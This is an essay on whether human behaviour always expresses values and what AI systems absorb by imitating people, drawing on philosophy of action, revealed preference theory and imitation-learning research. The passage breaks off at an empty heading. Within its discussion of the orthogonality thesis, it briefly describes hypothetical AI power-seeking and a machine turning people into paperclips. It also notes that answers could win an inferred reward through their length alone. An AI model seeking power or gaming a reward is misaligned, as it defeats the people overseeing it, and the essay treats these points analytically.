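# Is human behaviour ever value-free? What an AI learns about values by imitating people

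## The claim, the argument for it, and the terms it uses

A driver sees a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and slows down. She states no value and probably thinks of none, but she seems to value the pedestrian's safety more than the few seconds she loses. Much human behaviour is like this. People queue for buses and return lost wallets without announcing any principle, and an onlooker can usually say what they seem to care about. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if everything people do expresses values, a machine that learns by imitating people will take up values too, even if nobody writes any down for it.

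Carmakers already build machines that learn this way. At a demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's driving software, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that no line of code tells the car to slow down for speed bumps or give cyclists room. InsideEVs, a motoring news site, reported that the system trains on videos from Tesla cars on the road and mimics human drivers. When such a car slows for a pedestrian, it may have learned the drivers' regard for strangers, or only their timing on the brake. The conclusion that it has learned their regard depends on several separate claims.

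### The argument in five steps

1. Every human action expresses some value.
2. An observer can recover the value from the behaviour.
3. The value is the person's own.
4. A machine that learns to reproduce the behaviour acquires the value.
5. The machine ought to have the value.

Each of these claims could fail independently of the others, as the driver shows. She may brake by reflex, without expressing any value. She may have a value that nobody can identify from outside, since concern for the pedestrian and fear of a fine produce the same braking. Perhaps an instructor drilled the habit into her and she resents it every time, so that her braking expresses the instructor's value. The car may copy her braking without acquiring the value behind it. And if she also creeps through stop signs, a car that copies her faithfully has learned something that perhaps no car should. Regulators have had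 to consider that last possibility. Teslarati, another motoring site, reported on an official American study of whether self-driving cars may imitate human habits that blur the traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

Many authors assert only part of the argument. ScienceBlog reported on University of Washington researchers who concluded that AI agents can pick up a group's altruism by watching its members play a video game. Their conclusion concerns recovering and acquiring a value (steps 2 and 4) and does not depend on whether every action expresses one. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, rejects step 2 as it stands, because nobody can learn an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational the agent is. Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018),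 an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, identifies a problem with step 3, because what people do does not always reflect what they value. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim objects to step 5 in a Carnegie Mellon University talk, *AI Should Not Simply Mimic Human Behavior*.

### Heylighen's version for language models

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives an unusually full statement of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He applies it to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next word in billions of human texts. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria people use to rank options and choose between them. A few are absolute, such as the prohibition on abusing one's children, but most only influence the choice between acceptable options, as when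 a shopper picks the more sustainable of two otherwise equal products. Because people rely on most of their values without noticing them, Heylighen concludes that no programmer could write them all down, so he looks to learning from text instead.

Heylighen argues that people who write for others usually put forward arguments and plans that their readers will find morally acceptable, and that published texts seldom recommend murder or theft. Writers' values therefore affect which words tend to follow which, and a model that learns to predict those words learns a pattern that the values helped to produce. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is ___". A trained model will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong and unjust", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport", even though nobody gave it a rule about killing. Later training, in which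 human raters reward some answers and mark down others, strengthens this tendency.

Heylighen also gives a reason why the model must take up values together with knowledge. Any intelligent system faces far more possible actions than it could examine. Chess allows about 30 moves a turn for about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Computer scientists call this the frame problem. In Heylighen's account, organisms cope because their values direct attention to what is relevant. Language models avoid the problem by producing only the few continuations that human writing makes plausible, and readers would find a continuation plausible only if it is both factually right and morally acceptable.

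He infers from this that the *orthogonality thesis* does not apply to language models. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable system could pursue any goal. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen answers that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as raw material, however much chemistry it knew, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step. He applies the same reasoning to the prediction that advanced systems will seek power and resources whatever their final goal is. Each intermediate step would also have to be plausible given human writing, and he thinks a grab for power would not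 be.

Heylighen's argument is open to several objections. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and facts about systems trained on human text leave open what other designs could do. Heylighen's argument from the frame problem applies more widely, but it shows only that an intelligent system needs some filter for relevance, and that filter need not be humane. Go programs handle an astronomical number of positions by learning which ones are promising, and they use what they learn only to win. Heylighen would reply that a board game is a closed world, and that no single goal could guide a system through an open one. He may be right, but a filter built around paperclips seems no harder to conceive of than one built around survival. His premise about the texts is also generous. According to *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, large language models often produce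 racist and sexist text when prompted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they give ethical answers by default.

The most serious problem is the definition of "value". If a value is any criterion by which someone consistently picks one thing over another, then almost every action expresses one, because almost every action is a choice the person would make again in similar circumstances. The only exceptions are slips and one-off impulses. Step 1 is therefore nearly true by definition, whatever people actually do. The definition also counts a compulsion to check the stove nine times as a value, just as it counts honesty.

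Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already argued that preference is too thin a notion to define value. Economists treat a preference as a black box that turns a situation into a choice, which leaves out the reasons for the choice. In one of his examples, a psychological test, a small child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that she will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway and so receive two. Judging only by their choices, an observer would have to conclude that these children prefer fewer treats, a description Sotala presumes the children would not accept.

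The definition of "value" matters because the word must mean the same thing in step 5 as in step 1. If it means any systematic preference, then step 5 means that a machine ought to have people's systematic preferences, including the stove-checking and the misdirected pointing, and few people would accept that. Those who find step 5 attractive have a richer sense of "value" in mind, one that covers things like kindness or fairness, and in that sense step 1 is no longer true by definition.

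### What counts as a value

The argument needs a definition of "value" under which its claim could be false. Here, a value is something a person holds to be good, important or worth pursuing, not just anything that moves them to act. Behaviour is *value-free* if it neither expresses nor presupposes such a view. Several recent papers on language models use similar definitions. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), on steering models towards chosen values, describes values as abstract principles that hold across situations and guide people when norms or incentives conflict. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) adds that society and culture shape the principles by which people judge and act.

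*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses the word "values" in a much weaker sense. It defines them for its human annotators as "character traits or behaviors expressed in text", so a reply that contains jokes displays the value of humour. This definition works for sorting chatbot replies, but it also makes values easy to find in a machine. Finding them in this sense should not be taken as evidence that the machine considers anything important.

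A few related terms differ in meaning from "value". *Behaviour* is anything an observer sees a person do, including sneezes and slips, while *action* is the part the person does intentionally. Theories of intentional action disagree on whether every action must aim at something the agent sees as good. A *preference* ranks one option above another, all things considered. A *revealed preference*, as economists use the term, is a ranking that an observer assigns to someone based only on their choices, such as the ranking that treats children as lovers of small portions. *Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection, of their own desire or choice. The resentful driver has a settled habit of braking for pedestrians, and an observer could assign her a revealed preference for doing so, but she does not endorse it.

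### What it means to absorb one

"Absorbing" a value is ambiguous too. An anthropologist may find a village's code of honour repugnant but know it well enough to predict how a family will answer an insult. She *represents* the value, because she can predict what people who have it will want. An actor who plays an insulted father *expresses* the value, because his words and gestures reflect it during the play. A father in the village *holds* the value if it guides him across varied situations, including ones where nobody prompts him and ones where he loses something by acting on it.

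Heylighen's evidence mainly concerns whether models represent and express values. A model that completes the sentence about killing with "morally wrong" can predict what people write, and its output reflects the value. This does not establish whether condemnation of killing would guide the model in a long task where no such sentence appears. Heylighen grants models only "acquired preferences" and denies them "inherent values". He argues that living things must keep themselves going or die, and that the difference between good and bad begins with this need, whereas a language model has nothing at stake and gets its goals from the user. He also accepts that one model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values, which he considers useful flexibility. A sceptic would take this as a sign that the model expresses many values but holds none firmly.

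Researchers have found ways to test for the difference between expressing values and holding them. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports on models that were given values in the prompt and then answered questionnaires about behaviour, such as which charitable causes they would give to. In most settings, the links between values and choices resembled those in human data. The models expressed values in a fairly rich way, but those values came from the prompt, and a different prompt would have supplied different ones. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests for something closer to holding values. For each scenario, a model first states whether it would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. It then advises a user in dialogue, once immediately and once after four written steps of reasoning, and the researchers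 compare the advice with the stated values.

Asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out what they are. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines whether a model's statements about itself are good evidence of how that particular model behaves, and finds that they largely are not. The statements reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which the paper calls "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". A model that declares its commitment to honesty may therefore be representing what assistants are like, much as the anthropologist represents the village.

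### Three ways of learning from behaviour

How much of a value a machine picks up may also depend on how it learns. The most direct method is *behavioural cloning*. Engineers record the situations a person faces and the action the person takes in each, then train the machine to make those actions as probable as possible. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the machine takes action *a* in situation *s*, training maximises the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over the recordings. This formula contains no term for the person's goal. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace the method to ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that learned to mimic human steering.

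That omission causes a practical problem. A small mistake takes a cloned driver into a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem on how these errors build up. If the clone errs at a rate ε in situations like those recorded, the best general upper bound on its total errors over *T* decisions grows with *T*²ε. With one error in a thousand and a hundred decisions, that term is 10. If the human expert can also correct the clone in the situations it gets into, the term falls to *T*ε, or 0.1. A driver who cares about pedestrians still has a reason to brake on a road she has never seen, whereas a clone has only what it learned from the recordings. With enough data, a clone might come to represent the driver's reason, because doing so would improve its predictions, but the method does not require this.

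*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does infer a reason of sorts, in the form of a *reward function*. This is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, and it must be one that the observed behaviour would serve well. The machine then takes whatever actions achieve high reward, which may differ from anything in the recordings. IRL therefore depends on step 2, the claim that an observer can recover the value from behaviour, whereas cloning can do without it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the recovered function is not unique, because different assumptions give different rewards.

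Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried cloning and an IRL-inspired method on the same 4,000 "expert" answers, half written for adults and half for children. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote these answers, rather than people. After a small language model was trained to clone them, an AI judge preferred its replies to those of the original model in 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the expert answers from the small model's own by eight measured properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Training the cloned model further, with the logarithm of the classifier's score as the reward, raised the figure to 85.8 per cent.

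So the answers contained usable information about what made them good, and copying missed some of it. But the inferred reward can only include properties that the researchers chose to measure, and their own analysis found that answers could get a high score through their length, a feature of the behaviour that hardly anyone values for its own sake.

*Next-word prediction*, the third method, is how language models learn in *pretraining*, the long first stage on large amounts of text, before *post-training* shapes how they answer. Formally it is a kind of cloning, as Sun and van der Schaar explain. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. After "The color of the sky is", for example, the writer's action was "blue". Unlike ALVINN, which copied driving, a language model copies what millions of people have written. People who write about driving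 explain why they braked and condemn those who did not, and no steering record contains this. Text therefore includes many values already put into words, along with a great many that writers only quote or invent. Experiments are needed to find out what models learn from this mixture.

### Two neighbouring claims

The argument from imitation is easy to confuse with two older debates about values. In the first, the German sociologist Max Weber asked scholars to keep their own evaluations out of their findings. His rule applies to inquiry and implies nothing about whether human action is ever free of values. The second concerns the claim that algorithms are value-laden because their designers make choices. The argument from imitation is about the people a machine copies, not the people who build it.

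Sterkenburg (2025) says in *Values in Machine Learning* that when we call an algorithm value-laden, we are describing its engineers' choices. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, engineers will accept more errors from a program that recognises human shapes if it switches on an office light than if it stops a car from hitting someone. Their decision about how many errors to accept would put values into the program even if it had never learned from a human being.

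In practice one machine can draw on both sources. Greenspun (2023), in *From Elon Musk, the book*, quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk on how Tesla selected its training videos. Human labellers graded clips of customers' driving, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Only clips with good grades went into training. If the car waits courteously at the crossing, its courtesy comes partly from the drivers in the clips and partly from Musk and the labellers, who excluded clips of worse driving.

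## The man who turns on radios: whether every action expresses a value

Plato and Aristotle held versions of the idea that every human action expresses some value. Medieval philosophers such as Thomas Aquinas said that whatever people desire, they desire *sub specie boni*, under the guise of the good. If nobody acts intentionally without wanting something, then people see some good in everything they intentionally do. The doctrine still has defenders, but its critics have described many cases that seem not to fit it, including a man who turns on radios for no purpose.

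### Why the claim is attractive

*The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate, opens with a writer who gets up from the desk, goes to the medicine cabinet and takes some eye drops. The writer's eyes felt tired, and drops seemed a good idea. A brain scientist could explain the movements, and a relative could point to an upbringing that taught obedience to doctors, but any explanation that leaves out how the action seemed to the writer misses why the writer did it. The writer's reason still explains the action even if the bottle turns out to contain an irritating saline solution. "Good" here covers anything that might count in favour of an action, including pleasure, relief and the lesser of two evils. Because it need not mean morally good, Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that psychopaths are no threat to the doctrine.

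Tenenbaum also describes a parallel between action and belief. People can criticise a belief for resting on poor evidence because believing aims at the truth. They can likewise criticise an action for resting on bad reasons and, according to the doctrine, this is because acting aims at the good.

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helped to revive the idea in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thought this made no sense unless he could name some respect in which the mud was desirable. Tenenbaum suspects that part of the oddity is grammatical, since a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and it is unclear what the man wants to happen. Other philosophers have given examples without that flaw, such as a person who wants to count blades of grass.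 These wants are puzzling too, but a critic can accept that and still insist that someone could have them.

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard modern account of acting for a reason. On this account, the agent has a *pro-attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The writer wants to rest tired eyes and believes that the drops will do it. Davidson used "pro-attitude" broadly, to cover passing fancies as well as moral principles. He accepted that, from the agent's point of view, there is always something to be said for an intentional action. Yet in the same article he describes a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who does not think it worth doing even at the moment he gives in. The man's yen is certainly a pro-attitude, but it is much less clear that it is a value.

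Social scientists were similarly divided in the 1950s. In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which means and ends people choose. He chose "desirable" rather than "desired" because a student may badly want to cheat and still consider cheating wrong. Five years later the sociologist Franz Adler proposed to identify values with what people do, because observers can see conduct but not conceptions. On Adler's proposal, step 1 is always true. But "behaviour expresses values" then means little more than that people behave as they do, and a student who is ashamed of cheating has the same values as one who cheats without shame.

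### Quinn's radio man

Warren Quinn, another American philosopher, asked readers in 1993 to suppose that he was in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw switched off. He does not turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add that the man will enter a room because he thinks there are radios inside, but will stay out if he thinks they are wired to explosives. His behaviour therefore responds to his beliefs and other desires, unlike a knee-jerk reflex. But he feels no attraction to the task and does not enjoy it.

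Quinn was arguing against the theory that desires are merely dispositions to act and that such desires give people reasons. If the theory were right, the man would have some reason to turn on the nearest radio, and Quinn thought he plainly had none. The disposition might explain what causes his hand to go to the switch, but it does not make the act sensible. Quinn argued that the act would be sensible only if the man thought that turning on the radio led to something good or away from something bad. Quinn was thus defending a link between reasons and values, but his example counts against step 1, because the man acts intentionally, even with some planning, and sees nothing good in what he does.

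Quinn stipulated that the man has only a disposition to turn on radios. A defender of step 1 could say that he must secretly like something about doing it, perhaps because silence makes him uneasy. That would be a natural guess about a real person, but it changes Quinn's example.

Smithies and Weiss respond more subtly that the man does not really want to turn on radios. If he considered what he was doing, he would notice that he has no wish to listen and that the habit benefits nobody, and he knows about the disposition only from watching himself. Smithies and Weiss hold that people have a reason to do something only if they could rationally conclude, on reflection, that they have one. The radio man could not, so he has no reason, and on their view a state that gives him no reason is not a desire. This may defend the doctrine as a claim about desire, but it does not support step 1, which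 is about action, and Smithies and Weiss themselves classify what he does as intentional.

Smithies and Weiss also disagree with Quinn about what the man lacks. They think he lacks a feeling of attraction, which can give someone a reason even without any belief that the attractive thing has value. People do feel drawn to things they know are worthless. If they are right, a person can act rationally, to some degree, on something that falls short of a value in the sense used here.

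Philosophers who hold the doctrine usually present it as a truth about the nature of action, so a single coherent exception would refute it, even if that exception were imaginary, like the radio man. A claim about real people depends instead on how much ordinary conduct resembles his. Anscombe herself allowed that people do some things "for no particular reason".

### Tearing up a photograph

Rosalind Hursthouse found more familiar exceptions in 1991. People jump for joy, ruffle a child's hair, cover their faces in the dark from shame, and tear at a photograph of someone who has made them angry. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, cite someone who gouges the eyes out of a picture from hatred. Hursthouse called such actions *arational*. They are intentional, and most are not contrary to reason, but the person does not do them for a reason. A football supporter who jumps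 when her team scores does so from joy, not because she believes that jumping will bring about something she favours. Hursthouse thought the emotion was enough to explain the action.

Michael Smith, defending an account of motivation that goes back to David Hume, replied that the usual pair of desire and belief is still present. The supporter wants to jump, and she believes that moving her legs in a certain way will count as jumping. Smith conceded that this explanation is unsatisfying unless it also mentions the emotion. Bennett (2016) observes in *Expressive Actions* that anyone puzzled by the jump will still ask why she wanted to jump. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* makes the stronger claim that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions.

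Bennett tries a different way of showing that people do these things for reasons. He recalls that he and his brothers decided to carry the coffin themselves at their grandfather's funeral. Custom and what they took to be their mother's unspoken wish both mattered to them, but he does not think that either fully explains the decision. Carrying the coffin seemed a fitting way to honour their grandfather, and they did it for its own sake, as a way of doing justice to their loss. Bennett suggests that ruffling a child's hair is similar, because it expresses a sense that the child deserves affection. If so, the action expresses a value quite directly, and Hursthouse overlooked the value only because she was looking for a further purpose.

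His account fits the coffin better than the photograph, because the brothers deliberated about the coffin. He admits that it does not cover everything people do out of emotion. For outbursts such as smashing dishes in a rage, the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an action can be less than fully intentional. The person did not choose to smash the dishes as a fitting expression of rage but could have, which distinguishes the outburst from a mere compulsion. This is a large concession, because the person did not in fact regard the action as good, even if they could have.

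Even so, tearing the photograph is different from turning on radios. The angry woman tears a picture of the person who wronged her, even though other paper may be closer to hand. An onlooker would learn something about what matters to her, whether or not she sees any good in the tearing. An action can therefore be evidence of a person's values without being an attempt to serve them.

### Wanting something because it is bad

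Augustine wrote in his *Confessions* that he once stole pears with no motive except wickedness itself. Michael Stocker in 1979 and David Velleman in 1992 made cases like this central to the modern attack on the doctrine. Velleman's main example was Milton's Satan, who pursues evil because it is evil. Stocker also used examples from ordinary psychology, including depressed people who still judge many things to be good but no longer feel drawn to them.

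Anscombe had already tried to accommodate Satan. She wrote that he does see something good in his rebellion, the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman retorted that a Satan who is after some good would be "a rather sappy Satan". Raz preferred to exclude such agents, arguing that Satan has inverted values and is attracted to contrariness, which makes his conduct intelligible without giving him reasons for it. David Sussman treated perversity as a damaged form of agency, because people who reject all justification cut themselves off from the social life that sustains their capacity to act. More recently, Taliaferro and Knuths defended the older view in *How Sinful Is Sin?* (2023) that people always do what appears to them good, or at least the least bad thing available.

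Kieran Setiya gives the example of a father who runs from a burning house and leaves his family inside. Setiya argues that the father could call the danger his reason for fleeing and still say it does nothing to justify him. Setiya concludes that people who act for a reason must be able to explain what they are doing, but need not see it as good. Tenenbaum objects that both halves of the father's statement may be true without his being able to believe them together. Similarly, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" might be true of someone, but nobody could sincerely think it. The comparison is not decisive, because people who act in panic do seem to recognise, sometimes while they are still running, that nothing excuses them.

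These cases damage the guise of the good more than they damage step 1. Augustine's theft was not value-free, since he needed a conception of wrong to steal the pears *because* it was wrong. But the cases do undermine the assumption that people pursue whatever they value. An observer who inferred that the young Augustine approved of stealing would have been right that a value was involved but would have got its direction backwards. Stocker's depressed people have values but do nothing about them, so a record of their conduct would omit much of what they care about.

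### Habits, tics and typing errors

Max Weber divided social action into four types. People may calculate the best means to their ends, act from a conscious belief that something is worth doing whatever the result, act from emotion, or follow ingrained habit. Weber called the last type *traditional* action and described it as an almost automatic response to familiar stimuli. He placed much of it on or beyond the border of meaningful action, and he thought most everyday conduct came close to this type. If he was right, much of ordinary life consists of actions that may not express a value.

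Raz could reply here too that the belief that an action has some good in it need not cross the agent's mind, provided that it helps to explain the action. Someone who locks the front door each morning while thinking about work would mention burglars if asked, and would probably stop bothering if the lock broke. Other habits are less responsive to circumstances. People press the light switch when they enter a dark room, even when they know the power is out. They may have acquired the habit because light is useful, but on this occasion they see no good in pressing the switch. Weber also recognised that people can keep up a tradition deliberately because they believe in it. In that case the habit does express a value, though to an observer it may look exactly like one that does not.

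Tics and slips are not actions, so strictly they are no objection to step 1, but they matter because engineers train machines on recorded behaviour. Velleman contrasts a person who stops a falling cup by reflex with one who does so intentionally, and a video might show the same movement in both cases. A steering log includes the swerve that followed a sneeze, and a collection of web pages includes typos such as "teh". Freud might have looked for a hidden wish behind some of these errors, but most have a more ordinary explanation. Behavioural cloning copies them all along with the intentional actions. An argument that starts from what people do intentionally therefore needs an extra premise before it applies to a training set.

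### Two readings of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "value". If it covers every pro-attitude, the radio man expresses a value each time he reaches for the switch, and so does the man with the can of paint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to get it. With that theory and this use of "value", step 1 is almost guaranteed for intentional action, but it only means that people who act are moved by something. Thomas Hobbes reached a similar result from the opposite direction when he wrote that people call "good" whatever they desire. Heylighen's "systematic preferences" would include turning on radios too.

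Now suppose that a value is something the agent judges to be good, which is close to Kluckhohn's definition and to the one used here. Step 1 is then a substantial claim about people, and the counterexamples are relevant to it. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* explains Williams's view that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". People often take that step, but the radio man does not, and neither does someone pressing a dead light switch.

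Tenenbaum takes a position between these readings. He treats desires as appearances of the good, which can persist when a person's beliefs contradict them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. In Gary Watson's example, a losing squash player feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, although he sees no value in doing it. On Tenenbaum's view, hitting the opponent *appears* good to the player for a moment, much as one line appears longer.

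This is a good defence of the guise of the good, and it also helps with infants, to whom things might appear good before they have any concept of goodness. It is less useful for the argument from imitation. If the player lashes out, his action expresses an appearance of goodness that he rejects. Few people would say that a machine had learned his values if it had learned to hit opponents. Whether people act against their own values is a separate difficulty, which belongs to step 3. So the claim that every action expresses a value is secure only if it is read too weakly to support the rest of the argument.

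### What a large record can still show

Some defenders no longer claim that every action aims at something the agent sees as good. "Birds lay eggs" is true although many birds never lay one, and "people act under the guise of the good" might be true in the same way. *The Guise of the Good* expresses doubt that this weaker claim could still give philosophers what they wanted from the doctrine, such as an account of what rational agency is. A machine that learns from thousands or millions of people can do without that account, as long as people with different values tend to behave differently.

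A driver's record at crossings can be evidence that she cares about pedestrians even if many of the individual actions that drivers take there do not express that value. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers who care slow down at 95 per cent of crossings and miss the rest through inattention. Indifferent drivers slow down at 70 per cent, from habit or fear of a fine, without any regard for the pedestrian. If an observer knows these rates, starts with even odds on which kind of driver she is, and sees her slow down once, the probability that she cares rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent. If she slows down at 19 crossings out of 20, and each crossing is independent of the others, the odds that she cares become (0.95/0.70)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.30), or about 55 to 1.

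This information is useful to a learner that only predicts behaviour. If there are equal numbers of each kind of driver on the road, a model that ignores the driver's history should predict an 82.5 per cent chance that she slows at the next crossing. A model that takes the 20 crossings into account should predict a chance of nearly 95 per cent. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours a model that tracks something closely tied to her concern for pedestrians, and nobody has to decide which instances of braking expressed that concern. The same could hold for text, if writers who condemn cruelty continue their sentences differently from writers who do not.

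The example assumes that the observer already knows a great deal about how each kind of driver behaves, and that the two kinds behave differently. If fear of a fine made indifferent drivers slow down exactly as often as the others, the observer could not tell them apart, however many crossings he watched. Isolated errors, such as sneezes at the wheel and mistyped words, are less of a problem because they vary in many directions and mostly blur the pattern in a large record. A habit that many people share does not average out, and neither does a compulsion that one person obeys every time. A machine trained only to copy Quinn's man would turn on radios very reliably, and nothing in its training data would distinguish his disposition from a love of radio.

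## The last apple in the bowl: whether choices reveal preferences

Economists have worked on a version of step 2 since the 1930s. They wanted to know what shoppers prefer, but they could only observe what shoppers bought. Their method, *revealed preference theory*, uses choices as evidence of preferences. On its strictest reading, a person's preferences are the pattern in their choices. If that is right, an observer can infer preferences from behaviour without considering what goes on in anyone's head. Difficulties arise even in ordinary situations, such as choosing from a fruit bowl with one apple left in it.

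### Samuelson's condition

Economists had long explained demand by *utility*, a measure of the satisfaction that each shopper supposedly tries to maximise. Nobody knew how to measure it, and by the 1930s many assumed only that a shopper ranks the things she could buy. The American economist Paul Samuelson thought this ranking was no easier to observe. In 1938 he set out to rid economics of both notions and derive the laws of demand from restrictions on choices alone, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024).

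His main restriction, which economists now call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that someone who picks *x* when *y* is available must not elsewhere pick *y* when *x* is available. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $12 on four apples and four pears. She could have had eight apples and two pears for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. A month later apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she pays $18 for eight apples and two pears, when the first basket would have cost only $12. She has picked each basket when she could have had the other, so no fixed ranking of the two explains both purchases.

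Samuelson could not derive everything he wanted from this condition. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker solved the problem with a stronger condition, which also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Although the theory was originally meant to eliminate utility, economists now routinely use it to fit utility functions to observed choices and predict other choices. Inverse reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but fits a reward function instead of a utility function.

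### The polite guest

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that no condition of this kind can tell an observer whether someone is choosing sensibly. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, asked his readers to imagine a guest at dinner. The fruit bowl reaches her with one apple in it. She can take the apple (*y*) or take nothing (*x*), and out of politeness she takes nothing. If the bowl had held a second apple (*z*), she would happily have taken one. Writing *C*(*S*) for what she picks from a set of options *S*, her choices are:

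*C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*}

*C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}

In the first case she picks *x* although *y* is available, and in the second she picks *y* although *x* is available, which Samuelson's condition forbids. She also breaks a condition that looks even harder to dispute. Whatever is best in a large set should still be best in a smaller set that contains it, just as the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in her own town. Yet she picks *y* when the other options are *x* and an apple she does not take, and picks *x* when that apple is removed.

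The guest is reasonable. She likes apples but dislikes depriving other people of the last one. An economist who saw only her first choice would conclude that she prefers having no apple to having one, and one who saw both choices would conclude that her preferences are inconsistent.

Such reversals can come from new information as well as from good manners. In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home, because he has learned something about his host from the extra option. His taste for tea and his manners are the same in both cases.

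Sen called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". An observer can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This is awkward for step 2, in which the observer infers values from choices, because on Sen's account the observer needs some idea of the values before the choices make sense.

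### Describing the apple differently

The standard reply is that the economist described the guest's options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another behind, so it needs its own symbol, *y*\*. Her choices then become:

*C*({*x*, *y*\*}) = {*x*}

*C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}

No pair of options now appears in both sets, so the conflict is gone. The new description is also more informative. It shows that the guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing, but prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, as we might expect of a polite person who likes fruit.

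But the same repair works on any choices. Suppose another guest takes an apple on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday, from identical bowls and for no reason. An economist can still call him consistent by treating "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" as different options. In the extreme case, the economist labels every option with a list of everything else on the table at the time. No option then occurs in two different sets, so nobody can break the condition. A theory that no choice could contradict also makes no predictions, because what the guest did with yesterday's bowl has no bearing on what he will do with today's.

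The theory therefore needs a rule about which descriptions to allow. Most people would accept "the last apple" and reject "an apple on Tuesday", because they know that people care about leaving something for others and seldom care about the day of the week. (Someone who fasts on Fridays does care, so for her the description should include the day.) Choosing between descriptions this way requires knowledge of what people value. As a defender of the theory could point out, anyone can record that an apple is the last in the bowl without having a view on manners. But a camera above the table would also record the apple's colour, its distance from the guest and the time on the clock, and the footage wouldn't show which of these facts made the guest hold back.

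### Romeo's mistake

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses Romeo to show that choices depend on what people believe as well as on what they prefer. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, takes her for dead and drinks poison. She is alive, so he could have had a life with her, and an observer who applied Samuelson's rule to his actual options would conclude that he preferred death to life with Juliet. In fact, he preferred death to life without her and wrongly believed that those were his only options.

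In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) borrows an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They behave the same way despite having opposite preferences. An observer who knows Tony's beliefs can infer his preference, and one who knows his preference can infer something about his beliefs, but seeing him eat there is not enough to infer either. A mathematical result about machines that infer rewards formalises a related point, with faulty reasoning instead of false belief.

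Hausman adds that people have preferences about many things they never get to choose. A voter does not choose who wins an election, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. Her past votes between two candidates help predict her vote between two others only because they are evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities. Beck also describes a problem about explanation. If a preference is just a pattern of choosing, then explaining that someone ordered the vegetarian dish because she preferred it amounts to explaining that she ordered it because she ordered it.

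Behaviour can still be good evidence of preferences. Tony would probably go to Vesuvio if someone told him it was open, and an observer who saw that would correct the first impression. But the observer is reasoning about a mind, using a theory of how beliefs and preferences combine. A wrong theory would lead the observer to infer the wrong preferences even from a complete record of choices.

### Choosing the smaller apple

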